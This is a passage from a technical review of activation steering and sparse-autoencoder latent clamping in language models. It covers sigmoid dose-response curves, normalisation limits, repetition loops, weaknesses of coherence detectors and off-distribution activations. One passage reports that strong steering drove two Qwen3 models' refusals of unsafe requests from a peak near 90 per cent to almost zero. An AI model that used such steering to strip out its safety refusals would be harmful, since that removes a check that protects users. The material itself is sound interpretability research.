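The same paper tests its predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The researchers built vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and sycophancy. For each, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed the concept. The contrasting texts came either from an empty prompt or from a prompt for the opposite concept. Each vector is the difference of means between the two sets, and a strength of 200 means adding 200 times that vector.

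The single-token plots show the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200. The probability of most of these tokens rose to a peak and then fell, while that of a few kept rising, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. At middle and late layers, the tokens usually fitted the concept: "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, "murderous" and "terror" for evil. At early layers, many were unrelated to it. The theory also predicts that the token with the highest m will become the most probable. This held at the last layer but generally failed at intermediate ones. The formula is nearly exact at the last layer, where only normalisation and the output matrix remain, so the failure at intermediate layers shows how much the layers after them alter the effect of clamping.

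The curves for whole concepts fit the prediction less well. At each strength, the model completed 12 prompts 32 times each, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly sigmoid, though the appendix claims only that the prediction came true more often than not. Early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and harder concepts such as lying gave messier results than joy. In some cases a punctuation mark became the most probable token over part of the range of strengths, and the concept disappeared from the text until the strength rose further.

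Some curves did not fit because the judge made scoring errors. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of that rise.

Counting completions also makes thresholds look sharper than they are. With 384 completions at each strength, a concept that appears in one in 1,000 completions would be missed about two thirds of the time. Its probability could rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and the curve would probably still show zero.

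Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, gave the clearest results. In every model it was lowest near zero strength, rose in both directions and levelled off at large strengths. The U shape near zero is a weak test, since almost any smooth measure of damage would have one. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) had reported a quadratic rise without making clear whether it held at all strengths. These results show that it holds only near zero.

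The levelling off is more informative because the simplified model does not predict it. Without normalisation, cross-entropy would eventually grow in proportion to the strength. In the three-word example, it would rise by 4.7 at s = 6 and by 8.3 at s = 8.

### Two possible answers

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached the same sigmoid by another route and tested it more precisely. They treat steering as a change in how probable the model takes a concept to be before it reads the prompt. Examples in the prompt then count as evidence for the concept. Both contributions add to the same log-odds:

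log-odds = a s + b + γ N^(1−k)

Here s is the strength as a multiple of a difference-of-means vector, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data.

The model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would make a given statement. The statements came from sets that describe personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. With only two possible answers, no third answer can overtake the promoted one, as "Eiffel" overtakes "Paris", so the softmax gives an exact sigmoid. The researchers varied the strength from −10 to 10 and put up to 128 examples in the prompt. For strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour at strengths not used in the fitting. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B were as good or nearly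 as good.

If context and steering add up in this way, a prompt that already makes the concept plausible needs weaker steering. This would explain some of the differences between prompts in the Eiffel Tower experiment. However, the formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. Steering also worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

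The sigmoid did not fit the results outside the limited range. As the strength rose further, the share of answers that matched the persona fell back towards 50 per cent, even when the prompt contained many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such high strengths move the activations out of the region where the model represents the concept linearly. The fall towards 50 per cent may mean that the model's answer stops depending on the statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so such a model would score 50 per cent whichever answer it gives more often.

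### Normalisation and the large-strength limit

The answer stops depending on the prompt because of normalisation. Before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the output matrix, a typical model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its length and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes a common variant in which the divisor is the root mean square of the entries. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive number then doesn't change the normalised result, so the next layer receives only the vector's direction.

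Adding a steering vector therefore reduces the prompt's share of a fixed total. If the steering vector is at right angles to the original residual vector and r times as long, the original accounts for 1/(1 + r²) of the squared length of their sum. That share is 75 per cent at r = 0.57, the best strength in the Eiffel Tower sweep. It falls to 50 per cent at r = 1 and to 9 per cent at r = 3.2, which is 10 times the latent's maximum.

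Proposition 4.1 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues describes the end point for a real transformer. The vector before the final normalisation is

h + s v + R(s)

where h is the residual stream at the steered layer, v is the steering vector and R(s) is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers works on normalised input, so R(s) stays within fixed bounds however large s becomes. The term s v has no such bound and eventually dwarfs the other two. The final normalisation then removes its length, and the logits approach the values that the output matrix gives for v alone. They are the same for every prompt.

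Strong steering can make the model repeat one token or produce a random mixture of a few, depending on the steering direction and on how large a push normalisation allows. In the three-word example, suppose that normalisation caps the effective push at s = 1 and removes the prompt's contribution. The probabilities then settle at 9 per cent for "the", 24 per cent for "Paris" and 67 per cent for "Eiffel" in every context. With a cap of 4, "Eiffel" would get 98 per cent. In both cases, cross-entropy levels off because more strength does no further damage once the predictions have stopped changing.

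*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides direct evidence that normalisation weakens steering. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained steering vectors worked worse at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. The researchers then trained vectors for several points between layers 24 and 25. Adding the vector just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25 removed most of the gap. The experiment does not show whether normalisation's division by length or its learned weights caused the loss.

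In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction of the residual stream vector did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

They then rotated vectors towards a concept and varied the length separately. At their strongest setting, which corresponds to adding a vector about as long as the original, making the rotated vector 20 per cent longer gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test. The extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept.

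Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more capacity for information besides the concept. But the next layer normalises the vector first, so it receives the same input whatever the vector's length. Length can make a difference only afterwards, when the layer adds its output to the vector. That output is the same size in both cases, so it changes the direction of a longer vector less. On this reading, later layers cause part of the damage through their response to the steered vector, and extra length reduces the effect of that response.

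### From added vectors to clamped latents

The theory is about difference-of-means vectors, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave sparse autoencoders to future work, but some of it also applies to clamping. Proposition 4.1 holds for any nonzero vector. Clamping differs from adding a vector only by the latent's natural activation, which becomes negligible as the clamp value grows, so the two have the same limit. The explanation of why a single token's probability rises and then falls requires only a fixed m for each token, which any direction has if the vector is added just before the output matrix.

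In the simplified model, a difference-of-means vector has a positive m for exactly the tokens of the target concept. A latent's direction has no such guarantee, because the latent is named after the texts that activate it and its direction may promote different tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen sort latents by whether the response to rising strength is steady, breaks down or goes through a "mode switch", in which it reverses while the text is still coherent. The theory allows a single token to reverse, as "Paris" does, but not the total for the target concept.

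Experiments with latents give clearer evidence of a rise than of a sigmoid curve. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two Qwen3 models refused unsafe requests most often at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 on the paper's scale. The larger model refused 90 to 95 per cent at its peak. At higher coefficients, refusals fell almost to zero. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, which combined several latents into each vector, success rates exceeded 90 per cent for four of the seven kinds of question but reached only 60 to 70 per cent for the other three.

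Much of the conflict between the sigmoid and the peak comes from what the researchers counted. The judge in the eleven-model test accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so a page of "murderous" would count as evil. A refusal has to be a sentence that declines a request, which a model that has collapsed onto a few tokens cannot write. The same steered model could therefore give a sigmoid on the lenient measure and a peak on the strict one, which determines the useful range of clamping strengths.

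The theorems also treat one prediction at a time, with a fixed prompt, whereas in generated text each token becomes part of the next prompt. They therefore don't cover the self-corrections reported in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, which happened at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text incoherent.

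## Repetition, gibberish and changes of behaviour at high strength

A model under very strong steering usually starts to repeat itself. It may repeat phrases, a single word or, at extreme strengths, a single token. Some latents first move the model into a new behaviour that is still coherent. The usual automatic checks for broken text can fail to distinguish this behaviour from repetition, because they catch repeated words but miss repeated phrases. In one experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, such a check passed all 96 answers at a strength where only 12 had a reasonably varied vocabulary and no repeated phrases.

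### Forms of breakdown

The four samples below come from additive steering, not clamping. The first is from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, and the last is from the Eiffel Tower experiment. The second and third are from *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, in which Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for latents that cause repetition.

| What repeats | Sample | Latent |
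|---|---|---|
| A phrase | "I ponder on the nature of self-examination", then "I ponder on the nature" again | #26221 in Qwen3-1.7B, coefficient 500 |
| The question | "Can an object have a negative distance traveled?", several times in place of an answer | #20199, for names of people and places |
| A few related words | "period period period", later "span" and "duration" | #14137 in Gemma-2-2B, for lengths of time |
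| One token | "E E E E E" | The Eiffel Tower latent in Llama 3.1 8B, coefficients above 10 |

Latents don't all pass through these forms in the same order. At a coefficient of 500, latent #26221 made Qwen reuse phrases. At 1000 the vocabulary shrank further, but the check for stuck words and similar faults flagged only 2 per cent of answers. For another Qwen latent, #2932, the check flagged 4 per cent of answers at 500 and 89 per cent at 1000.

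In the most extreme form of repetition, the model outputs a single token over and over. Templeton and colleagues saw this in Claude 3 Sonnet when they clamped latents to around 100 or −100 times their maximum activation. For the Eiffel Tower latent, clamping at 100 times the maximum would add a vector 17 to 32 times as long as the residual stream vector, so the prompt would have almost no influence. At −100 times the maximum, the added vector points away from the concept, so there is no reason to expect the repeated token to be related to the concept.

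"E E E E E" looks like a milder case of the same failure. The model seems to restart the name "Eiffel" at every token, whereas a model that was still following its own text should continue the "E" with the next token, "iff".

Breakdown doesn't always involve repetition. In the example from Durmus et al., Claude at a steering factor of 12 wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of finishing a sentence about a nurse. The text is mostly grammatical, so a search for repeated words wouldn't detect the breakdown.

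### How repetition could feed on itself

A language model's output becomes part of its input, and the model tends to repeat recent text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's context raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats of a sentence made it much more probable in every model tested, and even one recurring token was enough to start the effect.

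Clamping could set off this kind of loop. The clamp makes words about the concept more likely, and once some of them appear in the text, their presence makes them more likely still. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition usually raises a sentence's probability more when its initial probability is higher. A clamp raises the initial probability of phrases about its concept, so those phrases should be especially prone to looping.

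As an invented example, suppose a word has a 3 per cent chance of appearing at each point where it could come next, and its odds double every time it appears. It has to appear five times before its chance reaches about half, which takes 68 such points on average. If a clamp multiplies the word's odds by 8, its initial chance is 20 per cent and it needs to appear only twice, which takes about 8 points. A modest increase in strength would therefore start the loop much sooner, and a long answer would be more likely to fall into a loop than a short one.

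The Eiffel Tower results give this prediction only weak support. Fluency was lower in the test with longer answers, but the prompts also differed. Penalising tokens the model had already written reduced repetition and improved fluency, but it would probably do that whatever caused the repetition.

Similar evidence comes from models that listen and speak at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where nobody had used it and counted how often the model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted the word, the more often the model repeated it. In one of the two models tested, the word that dominated a loop was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

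The effects of steering could also build up inside the model, even if the text it writes doesn't change. As a model writes, it stores vectors for each token in a cache and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. A clamp at a middle layer alters what every later layer stores. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that these changes accumulate across layers and tokens into "oversteering", and proposes a single edit to the cache instead.

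*VERS* (2026) directly tested the effect of an altered cache. The researchers steered a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt by editing its activations at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in one answer. They then compared each token's probability with and without the edits, over 789 answers and 1.93 million tokens. The probabilities changed very little at tokens the researchers had not steered, so the altered cache had little effect. Repetition even fell over the course of a steered answer.

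That result may not carry over to clamping, which usually acts on every token. The answers averaged about 2,450 tokens, so 36 edits would affect fewer than 2 per cent of them. *VERS* cites work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation.

None of these experiments clamped a sparse autoencoder latent, so both forms of feedback are still hypotheses for clamping. An experiment could test them by leaving the clamp on and replacing the model's repetitive text with ordinary text. If the repeated word remained just as probable, the clamp alone would be enough to explain the loop.

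If strong steering made the model's prediction the same at every position, the output would be a random sequence of a few favoured tokens, such as "E E E E E" or a jumble of "period" and "span". The model could not repeat a ten-word sentence in the right order unless its predictions still depended on its earlier text. Repeated phrases therefore fit the feedback explanation better, though a single repeated token can occur without feedback.

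### Latents that make a model repeat itself

Yao and colleagues found large differences in the strength at which different latents cause repetition, which suggests that repetition is not only a general result of steering too strongly. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they first looked for the layers that contribute most to predicting a repeated token. They then steered with every latent in two of those layers, one at a time, and measured how repetitive the answers were.

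Their repeat score compares the words that occur more than once with all the words in a text:

R = Σ fᵢʷ over words with fᵢ > 1, divided by Σ fᵢʷ over all words

Here fᵢ is the number of times word i occurs and w is a weight. With w = 1, "the cat sat on the mat" scores 2/6, or 0.33, because "the" accounts for two of its six words. Yao and colleagues called a latent a "repetition feature" if steering with it gave a score of at least 0.4, a threshold they set by judging sample texts themselves. For each layer and set of questions, 10 to 14 of the roughly 16,000 to 32,000 latents qualified.

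The table gives average scores on questions that ask for a list, which make a model more likely to repeat itself even without steering. "Ordinary latents" are an equal number of latents that the researchers picked at random.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Ordinary latents amplified | Repetition latents amplified | Repetition latents turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
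| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

These scores are for all of a layer's repetition latents together. In Gemma, the most influential tenth of them, about one latent, was enough to raise the score to 0.51.

The two groups differ partly because Yao and colleagues chose the repetition latents for their high scores under steering. The last column is more independent evidence. Turning the repetition latents down to an activation of 0.01 roughly halved GPT-2's score. When asked for famous English songs, the unsteered model listed "The Godfather" over and over. With the latents turned down, it gave more varied titles, although many were still wrong. But the researchers did not turn down ordinary latents for comparison, and turning down the repetition ones barely changed the scores on everyday questions.

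These latents probably do not represent repetition. Most of those that appeared with more than one set of questions respond to names, times or mathematics, and none of the published labels mentions repetition. The latent for lengths of time made Gemma repeat "period", a word for the latent's own concept, which looks like ordinary breakdown at a fairly low strength. The latent that made a model repeat a physics question is a better candidate for representing repetition, because the question contains none of the names that the latent responds to.

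Which latents qualified also depended on the questions. At layer 22 of Gemma, 11 latents qualified on list questions, and only two of those also qualified on both of the other question sets. The threshold of 0.4 is easier to reach in some models than in others. GPT-2 scored 0.37 on list questions before any steering, so a small rise was enough for a latent to qualify.

"Repetition latents" could therefore be latents with a low breakdown threshold. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added a vector of length 1000 along each of two Qwen latents' decoder directions, 6 per cent of answers were broken for one latent and 89 per cent for the other.

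Yao and colleagues used only one strength, so they could not check whether text about the latent's subject appears at lower strengths than the repetition does. It isn't entirely clear what that strength was. They give it as 2, which is a raw coefficient in their formula but up to twice the latent's original activation in their description. The second reading is more plausible, because a vector of length 2 would be far too short to produce "period period period" in Gemma-2-2B. It would be about 0.3 per cent of the residual norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured two layers earlier.

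### What coherence checks miss

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen began with a detector of the kind that steering studies commonly use. It flags a text if any of these is true:

- The text has fewer than 20 characters.
- The same word occurs at least six times in a row.
- The same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

They then added measures of vocabulary. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The diversity ratio compares the average type-token ratio of steered answers with that of unsteered answers to the same prompts, so a value of 1 means normal variety. They call a text intact if no five-word sequence occurs twice and its type-token ratio is above 0.60.

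With latent #26221 at a coefficient of 500, the detector flagged none of Qwen's 96 answers, though only 12 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. The diversity ratio was 0.46. The detector misses recycled phrases because no word in them appears twice in a row.

Steering with latent #21165 made Qwen write long strings of words separated by commas, such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". The detector flagged none of this text because it only matches repeats with nothing but spaces between them. The text's type-token ratio was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for unsteered answers.

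A more elaborate detector helps, but it also has gaps. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), a study of a different way to edit a model's internal state, counts a text as looping if any of these holds:

- It ends with a unit of up to 40 characters that occurs at least five times in succession and fills at least 18 characters.
- At most a quarter of the last 30 words are distinct.
- At most 40 per cent of the eight-character sequences in the last 120 characters are distinct.

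A model that only repeated "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications." would pass all three tests. With the space after it, the sentence is 65 characters long, over the limit of 40. It has 10 different words, so a third of the last 30 are distinct, and about 58 per cent of the eight-character sequences are distinct. After ten repeats, though, the text's type-token ratio would be 0.1. The researchers also had a language model judge the fluency of some of the answers, which should catch such cases.

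Vocabulary measures can miss gibberish, because gibberish can contain many different words. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three latents together at −1000, the detector flagged 31 per cent of answers, but the diversity ratio was 0.95. The type-token ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so comparisons are fair only between texts of similar length.

The test for intact text is too strict for some subjects, such as recipes and instructions, which naturally repeat short sequences of words. On prompts of this kind, one mild intervention left the diversity ratio at 0.92, but only 16 per cent of answers counted as intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose the test's limits by looking at examples and did not check them against human ratings.

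They also tried to detect nonsense by giving each steered answer to the unsteered model and averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token. Nonsense should get low probabilities and therefore a high score, so they set a limit of twice the normal value of 0.33. At a coefficient of 500, the comma-filled text from latent #21165 scored 0.41, well below the limit. The probability of a typical token fell only from about 72 to 66 per cent.

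Latent #26221 failed the same test, with a score 6.8 times normal, even though some of its answers were fluent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the measure works backwards, because recycled text is more predictable than a real change of style. That explanation can't be complete, since most of the answers from #26221 also recycled phrases. The score seems to depend on both how repetitive a text is and how unusual its style is, so neither a high nor a low score shows that the text is coherent.

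### A steady rise and a false peak

Measuring coherence separately can show that similar dose-response curves have different causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared two latents in Qwen3-1.7B that are both more active in philosophical answers. At each coefficient, they collected 72 answers across six prompts, three about the model's interests and three practical, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. The table gives the share of answers containing at least one of eight words, such as "consciousness", "reality" and "meaning", and the share that the three-rule detector flagged.

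| Coefficient | #22082: philosophical words | #22082: flagged | #2932: philosophical words | #2932: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 0% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 0% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 0% | 51.4% | 4.2% |
| 1000 | 91.7% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 88.9% |

The curve for #22082, whose label is about humans making art, rises until the highest strength, where it drops by five answers out of 72. The detector flagged four answers at that strength, so breakdown probably explains most of the drop.

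With #2932, a latent for metaphysical questions, clamped at 1000, 64 of the 72 answers were word loops or a jumble of tokens. The philosophical words disappeared because the model had stopped writing sentences rather than because it had changed the subject. This is why the curve seems to peak and then reverse.

The steady rise for latent #22082 is a rise in philosophy vocabulary and does not show that the text is coherent. In a later check, automated judges called one of this latent's most altered sets of answers degenerate, although the detector had passed it.

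The gap between no effect and breakdown was narrow for a third Qwen latent, #29108. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used it to try to bring philosophy into the practical answers, which they checked for a shorter list of four words. At strength 500, none of the answers contained any of the words and the diversity ratio was 0.92. At 1000, 56 per cent contained at least one, but the diversity ratio had fallen to 0.39. Any useful range for these prompts would lie between the two strengths.

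Llama-3.1-8B gave a much cleaner result. When latent #38565, which is about the abilities of AI systems, was clamped at coefficients up to 5, no practical answers contained its vocabulary. At 10, between 50 and 80 per cent did, depending on the prompt. The diversity ratio was 1.09 and 83 per cent of answers were intact, so steering can introduce a new subject without making the model repeat phrases.

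This study adds decoder directions instead of clamping, so a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unsteered. At 500 or −500, clamping should shift the model's activations by a similar amount. Across all the Qwen latents, the largest gap in average activation between the philosophical and practical answers was about 32, which is small next to 500, although individual tokens can be far above the average.

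### A switch to another behaviour

A mode switch is a reversal that occurs while the text is still coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's best example is latent #3997 in Gemma-2-2B, which is most active when the model writes that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. They asked the model three questions about its interests and collected 36 answers at each coefficient.

An answer counted as having a disclaimer if it contained any of ten patterns such as "as an AI". It counted as having a "we" voice if its first three sentences had at least two words like "we" or "our", and more of these than of "I" or "my".

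| Coefficient | Disclaimer | "We" voice | Flagged | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 0.36 |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% | 0.98 |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% | not given |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | not given |
| 200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| 400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.51 |

Without steering, Gemma typically began by explaining that it doesn't enjoy things as humans do. At a strength of −200, it began one answer about its favourite subject with "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". Its vocabulary at that strength was as varied as normal and 89 per cent of its answers were intact, so breakdown does not explain the change.

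Whether one behaviour replaced the other is less clear. At −200, every answer used the "we" voice and 61 per cent still had a disclaimer, so at least 22 of the 36 had both. The disclaimer rate also doesn't reverse within the coherent range. It stays level from 200 down to 0 and then falls as the steering becomes more negative, as expected from suppressing a latent for disclaimers. The "we" voice is surprising because nothing in the latent's label suggests it, and a researcher who counted only disclaimers would have missed it.

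The curve for Qwen's latent #26221, whose label is also about AI disclaimers, does reverse. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this latent on eight questions, such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 answers to each.

| Coefficient | Disclaimer | Philosophical words | Flagged | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 56.2% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
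| 0 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 61.5% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| 1000 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers were most common without steering and became less common with steering in either direction. Amplifying the latent removed them, which suggests that it doesn't simply promote disclaimers. At a strength of 500, Qwen wrote like someone deep in thought, with phrases such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of this style rose from 0.6 to 15 per 100 words. The same style appeared on eight other questions about the model's inner life.

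The change of style is real, but at a coefficient of 500 only one answer in eight was intact. Most of the others began in the contemplative voice and then became repetitive. By 1000 none were intact, although the detector flagged only 2 per cent. The change of behaviour and the start of breakdown therefore appear at the same strength, and a sweep of only five coefficients can't show whether the change comes first.

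A separate labelling test supports the finding that the style changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Claude Opus 4.7 steered answers on several subjects, without telling it that the answers were steered, and asked what concept the answers shared. In two independent runs, it described contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". For texts that naturally activate the latent, it described personal reflection and did not mention other topics.

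### The search through 50 latents

To look for more switches, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept the 50 Qwen latents that best distinguished philosophical answers from others, and generated 12,000 texts. They fixed the rule in advance. For each latent, they listed nouns that recur in the texts where it is most active. A switch required a strength at which three things were true:

- The share of answers with those nouns was at least 30 percentage points below its peak.
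- The three-rule detector flagged fewer than 10 per cent of answers.
- The surprise score was less than twice normal.

The rule classed 38 latents as steady or flat, 11 as cases of breakdown and one as a switch. The switch was #21165, the latent that produced strings of words and commas. When the researchers added minimum levels for vocabulary and for the share of letters in the text, the rule classed no latents as switches.

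They also searched without a list of nouns, by measuring how far each latent shifted the overall mix of nouns in the answers. Two automated judges then assessed each of the ten largest shifts that had passed the improved coherence check. The judges were told to reject a shift unless the evidence was convincing, and in all twenty verdicts they found the text degenerate.

The screen therefore found no further coherent switch, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. Its rule did not even pick out #26221, because steering made that latent's listed nouns more frequent and the latent's surprise score was too high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen think the screen found no others because Qwen stays coherent over only a narrow range of strengths, and its text is already recycling phrases by the time steering changes its style. They have not run the screen on Gemma or Llama, where they found changes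 of behaviour in text as varied as the unsteered model's.

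## How clamping takes activations outside their normal distribution

Clamping can put a language model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The clamped latent's value may be higher than any recorded, the residual stream vector may have an unusual length or direction, or the latent may be active alongside others that never accompany it in real text. Such a combination can occur even when the clamped value is no higher than the latent's maximum activation. The damage depends only partly on how far the clamp moves the vector, because moves of the same size in different directions can have very different effects.

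### Three kinds of departure

Any clamp above 1 times the maximum gives the latent a value that it never reached in the reference dataset. This value affects the later layers only by changing the residual stream vector, which is all they receive. The latent's activation itself is a number that researchers calculate with the autoencoder.

Clamping can make the activation vector unusually long or point it in an unusual direction. But activation vectors for ordinary tokens also vary in length and direction, so a large change could move the vector from one normal region to another.

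Unnatural combinations of active latents are the hardest departure from the normal distribution to avoid. The Eiffel Tower latent is rarely active in ordinary text, but clamping makes it active on every token, even in a request for business ideas. The related latents that a real mention of the tower would activate stay inactive.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that combining coordinates from different natural vectors can produce a vector outside the natural set. Suppose that a model's natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Every such swap stays inside the set only if any natural value of one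 coordinate can occur with any natural values of the others.

The theorem also applies to latents if we use their activations as the coordinates. Clamping a latent at a value it has in some other text is then a swap. Latents for related subjects tend to be active together, so some of these clamps must give combinations of activations that no text produces. The theorem doesn't identify these clamps or show that they harm the model.

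### How far the vector moves

Suppose a clamp adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream vector and r times as long. By Pythagoras, the sum is √(1 + r²) times as long as the original vector, and its cosine similarity with the original is 1/√(1 + r²). The table applies these formulas to the Eiffel Tower latent, using a residual norm of 15.

| Multiple of the maximum | Added length, as a fraction of the norm | Length of the result | Cosine with the original |
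|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.89 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.35 | 0.30 |

With the higher estimate of the norm, a clamp at 10 times the maximum would give a length of 1.97 and a cosine of 0.51.

The moves in the first two rows are not large compared with the differences between natural activations, at least in GPT-2. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that activations at an early layer have a typical length of about 56, and that activations from different texts are about 40 apart on average. Replacing one natural activation with another therefore moves the vector by about 0.7 of its length, slightly more than clamping the Eiffel Tower latent at twice its maximum would.

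Clamping also makes the activations of different tokens more alike, because it pushes them all in the same direction. If two tokens have equally long vectors at right angles to each other and to the push, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to r²/(1 + r²), where r is the length of the push divided by the length of either vector. The similarity is 0.29 when clamping at twice the latent's maximum activation and 0.91 at 10 times. At moderate strengths, each steered vector might look fairly normal on its own, while the vectors across the sequence are too similar to have come from real text.

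The right-angle assumption is nearly correct in the one case we can check. The length ratio multiplied by the cosine equals 1 if the push is at right angles to the original activation, more than 1 if it points partly the same way, and less than 1 if it points partly the opposite way. For latent #29108 in Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a ratio of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.86 at a coefficient of 500, and a ratio of 1.58 and a cosine of 0.65 at 1000. The products are 1.01 and 1.03.

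*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes repetitive text under strong steering to drift away from natural activations. Its remedies include rescaling the steered vector to its original length and limiting its component along the steering direction to the feature's natural range. Neither would activate the other latents that normally accompany the clamped one, so the combination of active latents could still be unnatural.

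### Pushes of the same size

If distance from the original vector explained the damage, any push that produced the same length ratio and cosine would cause the same damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this on Qwen by pushing along latent #29108 (philosophy of mind) alone, along that latent combined with the latents for AI disclaimers and for wonder, and along 50 random directions. They used the same six prompts as for latents #22082 and #2932.

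They looked for placeholder text, which keeps the layout of a recipe or set of instructions but fills it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)" in a tomato soup recipe.

| Push | Length ratio | Cosine | Placeholder text | Flagged as broken | Diversity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #29108 alone, at −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Three latents together, at −500 each | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
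| Random directions, at −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Placeholder text was flagged in 9.7 per cent of answers when the three latents were pushed together, compared with 0.25 per cent for random directions. The true gap is probably wider, because when the researchers read the six flagged answers from random directions, three contained only ordinary abbreviations such as "fiscal year (FY)" and two were loops. All seven flagged answers from pushing the latents together were real cases. Four of these were among the 12 answers to the recipe prompt, for which random directions produced two flagged answers in 400.

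Pushing Qwen's activations in random directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, as much as #29108 did alone. The usual detector flagged the resulting answers about twice as often as those from the joint push. The answers mostly kept to the task. Of 40 recipes from five random directions, 31 had a normal structure and mentioned tomato or olive oil. In Qwen, the size of the push is a fair guide to whether the text will get worse, but the direction affects how it gets worse.

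Five other sets of three latents provide a stricter test. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose latents that are active in practical answers but don't distinguish philosophical answers from them, and matched the length of each set's combined push to that of the original set. None of the 360 answers contained placeholder text. Depending on the set, the detector flagged 8 to 54 per cent of answers, and the diversity ratio ranged from 0.30 to 1.17. The prompts and the length of the push were the same for every set, so most of this variation must come from the directions of the pushes.

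The researchers repeated the comparison on the practical prompts with three latents from Gemma-2-2B and three from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of answers the detector flagged.

| Model | Direction of the push | Three latents | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Positive | 58.3% | 1.7% |
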